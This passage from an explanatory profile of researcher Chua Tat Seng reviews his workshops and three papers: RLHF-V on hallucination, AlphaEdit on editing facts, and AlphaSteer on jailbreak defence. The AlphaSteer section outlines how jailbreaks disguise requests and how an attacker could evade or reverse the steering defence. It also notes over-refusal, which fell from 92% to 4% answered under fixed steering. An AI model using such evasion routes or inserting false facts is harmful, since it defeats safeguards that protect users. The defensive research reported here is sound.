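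Hall called for long-term research, shared datasets and a common language for AI governance. Jungpil Hahn, an NUS professor and a mentor at the event, argued that technical solutions were not enough and that designers also had to consider people, organisations and society. At the end, the teams presented proposals, commented on one another's work and attended a "funding clinic".

These accounts include no project that received money as a result. RAi UK reports that an earlier sandpit with an Indian research centre led to two supported projects, with each side paying for its own researchers' time. The Singapore proposals could lead to projects in the same way, but the only reported outcomes so far are ideas and contacts.

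The centre's own workshop followed on 29 and 30 April. Tsinghua University counted nearly 170 participants from seven countries, including academics, officials and people from industry. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua spoke about the move from language models to AI agents. Hall spoke about the unintended consequences of AI and called for stronger governance of its risks.

"Responsible AI" was the theme of the whole event, but the programme had only one session dedicated to it, which ran for two and a half hours on the first morning. That session included reports from the sandpit and a panel in which Hall questioned researchers from Tsinghua, NUS, Nottingham and King's College London. Several afternoon talks were also about safety. Alan Zhao of the company ScitiX was to speak on how a model's safety can drift during further training, and Jiaheng Zhang of NUS on auditing language models with "verifiable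 computation", which lets an outsider check that a computation ran as claimed. The second day covered healthcare, search and robots. Search, the centre's founding subject, shared a 70-minute session with personalisation.

More than 30 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers from the three universities also discussed future joint work. Tsinghua University says these discussions helped shape the direction of the collaboration, but reports no specific agreement or new project.

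The programme ended with plans for another NExT workshop, to be held in Suzhou, China, on 23 and 24 October 2026. Wei Ji of Nanjing University, which has a campus in Suzhou, was scheduled to announce it. The plans suggest that the partners intended to continue, but they do not confirm that the workshop took place.

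## The turn to trustworthy language models

In Chua's recent work, a trustworthy model makes few false statements, refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, and lets its owners correct what it has learned. He is the last author of a paper on each aim.

This is a narrow meaning of "trustworthy". The three papers do not focus on whether a model treats different groups fairly, protects private data or deceives its users on purpose. They also leave open who decides which requests are harmful and which facts need correcting. The editing method works equally well for inserting false facts, which is what its main test does.

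The turn dates from about 2023. The first of the three papers appeared that December, and CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, accepted it for 2024. The other two followed in 2024 and 2025. NUS Computing also lists a S$4.9 million public grant for 2025 to 2028, titled "Trustworthy Multimodal Foundation Models: A Scalable Multi-Agent Approach". A multimodal model handles images, sound or video as well as text. The grant is the largest on Chua's profile since the S$12 million for NExT++.

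### Correcting false descriptions of images

A multimodal model shown a photograph of an empty street may describe a person in it, because streets and people often appear together. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce such errors in a model called Muffin.

Developers commonly train models on human rankings of whole answers. But answers are hard to rank when one gets the time on a clock wrong and another miscounts the people, and a ranking does not identify which words were false. Yu and colleagues instead asked people to rewrite only the false segments. If the model wrote "two people beside a red bus" and the picture showed one person, the annotator changed "two people" to "one person".

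They collected corrections for about 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections were about objects, 20% about positions and 16.5% about numbers.

Training then made the corrected answer more probable relative to the original. It scored each answer as follows:

score = (1/N) × [sum of log p over unchanged words + 5 × sum of log p over corrected words]

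Here p is the probability the model gives to a word, and N is the total weight of the words, which stops long answers from scoring higher. Two corrected words in a ten-word answer carry 10/18 of the weight, or 56%, instead of 20%.

People then checked the models' answers to 146 test questions. The table gives the percentage of answers with an error.

| Model | Any false statement | False statement about an object |
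|---|---|---|
| Muffin, before training | 74.7 | 33.6 |
| With ordinary question-answering data only | 65.1 | 34.3 |
| RLHF-V, all words weighted equally | 57.5 | 21.9 |
| RLHF-V, full method | 55.5 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time | 45.9 | 22.6 |

The paper's abstract reports that the method cut the hallucination rate by 34.8%, but this relative fall, from 33.6% to 21.9%, covers only hallucinations about objects. False statements of every kind fell by a relative 26%, and half of that came from the ordinary question-answering data. The extra weight on corrected words made a difference of only three answers out of 146. The corrections clearly helped with objects, but more than half of the final model's answers still contained something false.

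According to the paper's contributions note, Yu and Yao designed how feedback was collected, and Yu designed the training method. Chua, his NExT co-director Sun Maosong and two others gave advice.

### How AlphaEdit protects old facts

Some errors come from facts that a model learned wrongly or that have since changed. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for correcting many such facts one after another, which researchers call sequential editing.

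The method treats one of the model's weight matrices, W, as a memory. When the model reads "The latest Olympic Games were held in", its earlier calculations produce a vector k, the key. Multiplying the key by the matrix gives another vector, the value v, which makes "Paris" a likely next word:

v = Wk

To change the answer, an editor adds a matrix Δ to W so that the same key produces a new value. The difficulty is that thousands of other facts depend on the same weights. Older methods such as MEMIT choose the Δ that minimises

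‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ holds the keys of the facts to change and V₁ their new values, while K₀ and V₀ hold the keys and values to preserve. The formula adds the error on the new facts to the damage to the old ones, so a method that uses it may do some damage to the old facts to improve the edit.

AlphaEdit removes the part about old facts from the editing objective and replaces the change Δ with ΔP. The matrix P projects the change onto the null space of the old keys, which removes any part that would act on those keys. As a result, ΔPK₀ = 0 and the old outputs stay the same.

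For example, a memory might have two weights, (2, 3), and one output. The old key (1, 0) gives 2, and the new key (1, 1) gives 5, which the editor wants to raise to 7.

| Change | New weights | Output for old key | Output for new key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3) | 2 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 4) | 3 | 7 |
| (0, 2) | (2, 5) | 2 | 7 |

Both changes produce the right new output, but (1, 1) also alters the old one. The old key's output depends only on the first weight, so a change to the second weight cannot affect it.

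The older formula would also choose (0, 2) here, because that change meets both requirements. The two methods differ when no change can meet both. Suppose the new key is (2, 0), which is parallel to the old one, and the editor wants to raise its output from 4 to 6. Both outputs now depend only on the first weight, so changing one changes the other. The older formula compromises by adding 0.8 to that weight, which gives 5.6 for the new key and 2.8 for the old one. AlphaEdit's projection removes the change altogether, so the old output stays at 2 and the edit fails.

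Nobody can list every fact stored in a model, so Fang and colleagues estimated the old keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. With that many keys, almost no direction is completely free, so they calculated an eigenvalue for each direction, which measures how heavily the old keys use it, and treated directions with values up to 0.01 as free. The protection is therefore close to exact for the sampled facts, and for other facts it depends on how closely their keys resemble the sampled ones.

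AlphaEdit's full formula also penalises large changes and changes to the results of earlier edits. Earlier edits therefore get only the softer protection that MEMIT gives to old facts.

### Results, award and authorship

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit mainly on three models, GPT2-XL, GPT-J and LLaMA3, which have 1.5, 6 and 8 billion weights. They made 2,000 edits to each, in batches of 100, with facts from two datasets. ZsRE consists of questions and answers. CounterFact supplies deliberately false facts, such as a wrong capital city, so that a model cannot pass by already knowing the answer. These are the LLaMA3 results on CounterFact, in per cent:

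| Method | New fact accepted | Also when reworded | Related facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit had the best score in every column, but its score for related facts still fell by almost 22 points. The mathematical guarantee evidently does not cover all the facts closely related to an edited one. AlphaEdit's advantage was also much smaller on GPT-J, where it successfully inserted 99.8% of new facts and MEMIT 98.6%.

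AlphaEdit preserved general ability better than the older methods did. On six language tasks, LLaMA3 kept its original performance after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while the scores of models edited with other methods were approaching zero after 2,000.

The best-known figure for AlphaEdit is a gain of 36.7%, but sources describe it differently. NUS Computing's *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects* (2025) describes it as the gain "in one case", over the next-best method on LLaMA3. The AlphaEdit paper presents it as an average, defined in the abstract as the gain from adding the projection to most existing methods and in the introduction as AlphaEdit's gain over the best of them. For LLaMA3 alone, the paper reports gains of 32.85% for new facts and 30.60% for reworded ones. These match AlphaEdit's lead over RECT in percentage points, although ordinary fine-tuning beat RECT on both measures. The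 NUS description is therefore wrong, and the detailed scores are a better guide than the 36.7% figure.

AlphaEdit won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, one of three papers chosen from more than 3,600 accepted, according to NUS Computing's *Prof Chua Tat Seng Receives Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025*. That notice attributes the work to Chua and names no one else, but the joint first authors are Junfeng Fang of NUS and Houcheng Jiang of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC). The corresponding authors are Xiang Wang and Xiangnan He, both at USTC, who had earlier worked with Chua on recommendation.

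### Later tests of AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) independently repeated the work with the original code and, in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main editing scores on all three models. On LLaMA3, for example, editing succeeded for 99.3% of the new CounterFact facts.

However, the edited models wrote incoherent text. The editing scores do not measure coherence, because they only compare the probabilities of two possible answers. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the code that generates text, and replacing that code seemed to fix the unedited models but not the edited ones. They could not tell whether the remaining incoherence came from the code or the editing.

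Results on newer models were uneven. The share of new CounterFact facts accepted was 99.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and 97.5% for Llama3.2-3B, but only 48.9% for Phi-3 and 45.3% for Gemma-2. The researchers suggest that Gemma-2 rescales the edited layer's output in a way the mathematics does not account for. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence against AlphaEdit, because in their tests even the unedited model rated Paris and Berlin about equally likely where the answer was Paris, which points to a problem with the set-up.

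They also went well past the original 3,000 edits. The next table shows the percentage of new CounterFact facts accepted as edits accumulated.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

Guessing between two answers would give a score near 50%. The score may have dropped because the edits had used up the free directions, but that does not explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely after another 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation. The separate tests of general ability give clearer evidence of damage. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

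Editing may weaken safety too. XSTest mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and tests whether a model refuses only the dangerous ones. Llama3-8B's score was stable until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. The other three models' scores changed little after an initial drop, but they had started lower and so had less room to fall. Because the score combines both kinds of request, it doesn't show whether Llama3-8B began to answer dangerous requests or to refuse harmless ones.

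Fang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their original claims covered up to 3,000 edits, and the study largely supports them within that range, except for the unexplained problem with generated text.

A broader objection is that editing may be unnecessary. A developer can keep current facts in a database, search it when a question arrives and put the relevant passage in the model's prompt. This leaves the weights alone, so it cannot damage other knowledge, and anyone can inspect the passage or delete it. But an edited model needs no search or extra text for each question. A search can also miss the right passage, and a model can fail to use the passage it receives.

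Fang and colleagues mention methods that supply facts in the prompt, but compare AlphaEdit mainly with other methods that change a model's weights. Their results therefore do not show that editing is the better choice. Supplying facts in the prompt looks safer for those that change often, such as prices or court rulings. Chua has also pursued that approach. His NUS profile lists two grants, worth almost S$1.4 million together, for language models that retrieve information to support investment decisions.

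### AlphaSteer and refusals

AlphaSteer applies the same projection to a different problem, jailbreaks. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, for example as fiction or in code, and many models that would refuse the plain request comply with the disguised one.

One defence is steering, or adding a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. Researchers average the activations for prompts the model refuses and subtract the average for prompts it answers. The difference is called the refusal direction. Adding it makes the model more likely to refuse, even when the prompt is harmless. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added it for every prompt, and the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 92% to 4%.

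They therefore made the added vector depend on the prompt:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here h is the activation, λ sets the strength and Δ is a matrix. A projection like AlphaEdit's makes Δh almost zero for a sample of harmless prompts. Sheng and colleagues then fitted the rest of Δ so that Δh was close to r for a sample of harmful prompts. In two dimensions, if harmless prompts lie along (1, 0) and a harmful one is at (1, 1), Δ can multiply the first number by zero and use only the second.

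The test applied seven kinds of jailbreak to 100 harmful questions. Usefulness is the average score on four tests covering general instructions, sensitive-sounding questions and mathematics.

| Model | Attacks blocked: no steering | Fixed r | AlphaSteer | Usefulness: no steering | Fixed r | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 100.0% | 91.9% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
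| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

These results are strong, but on Llama, AlphaSteer stopped only 63% of attacks that hide the request in a cipher. It also has AlphaEdit's parallel-key problem. If a harmful prompt produces activations much like those of harmless prompts, the projection removes most of the push towards refusal. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for such prompts.

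Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well the method works on larger models or on models that reason at length. They also warn that someone could reverse the vector to make jailbreaks easier.

A later comparison, in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), was less favourable to AlphaSteer. The paper reports that its own method kept more of a model's MMLU accuracy for a given steering effect on all three models tested, and that AlphaSteer did especially badly on Qwen2.5-7B. It also argues that AlphaSteer is harder to interpret, because its effect comes from three connected calculations, while the newer method uses a single adjustable gate for each token (a word or part of a word). The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but it suggests that AlphaSteer's small loss of usefulness may depend on the test.

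Leheng Sheng of NUS and Changshuo Shen of USTC are joint first authors of AlphaSteer. An Zhang of USTC is the corresponding author, and Chua is the last of nine authors.

### What Chua has said himself

Chua's clearest public statement on trust comes from his keynote at RecSys 2023, a conference on recommender systems. In the abstract published by ACM RecSys, he named trust in generated content as the first challenge to solve before people could widely use language models for search and recommendation. He expected the models to make mistakes because of flaws in their training data, and to lack knowledge of some specialised fields. He proposed developing ways for models to assess their own output and for outside systems to check it.

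His second challenge was to combine generated text with retrieved information, which he considered necessary in fields that depend on the latest data, such as finance and healthcare. This approach is closer to supplying facts in the prompt than to editing them into the model's weights. SIGIR Forum's *December 2023* (2023) lists Chua as the only author of the written version of the talk.

A listener's notes on a talk with the same title, *Towards Generative Search and Recommendation*, record an expected error rate of at least 20–30% for language models, especially in specialised fields. They also list trust, auditing and "human-in-the-loop" decisions as subjects for university research. The notes are second-hand and undated, but the error rate probably refers to models from around 2023.

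These remarks concern reliability. Chua has made no known public statement on government regulation of AI or on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, though he may have discussed either subject in the Chinese-language press.
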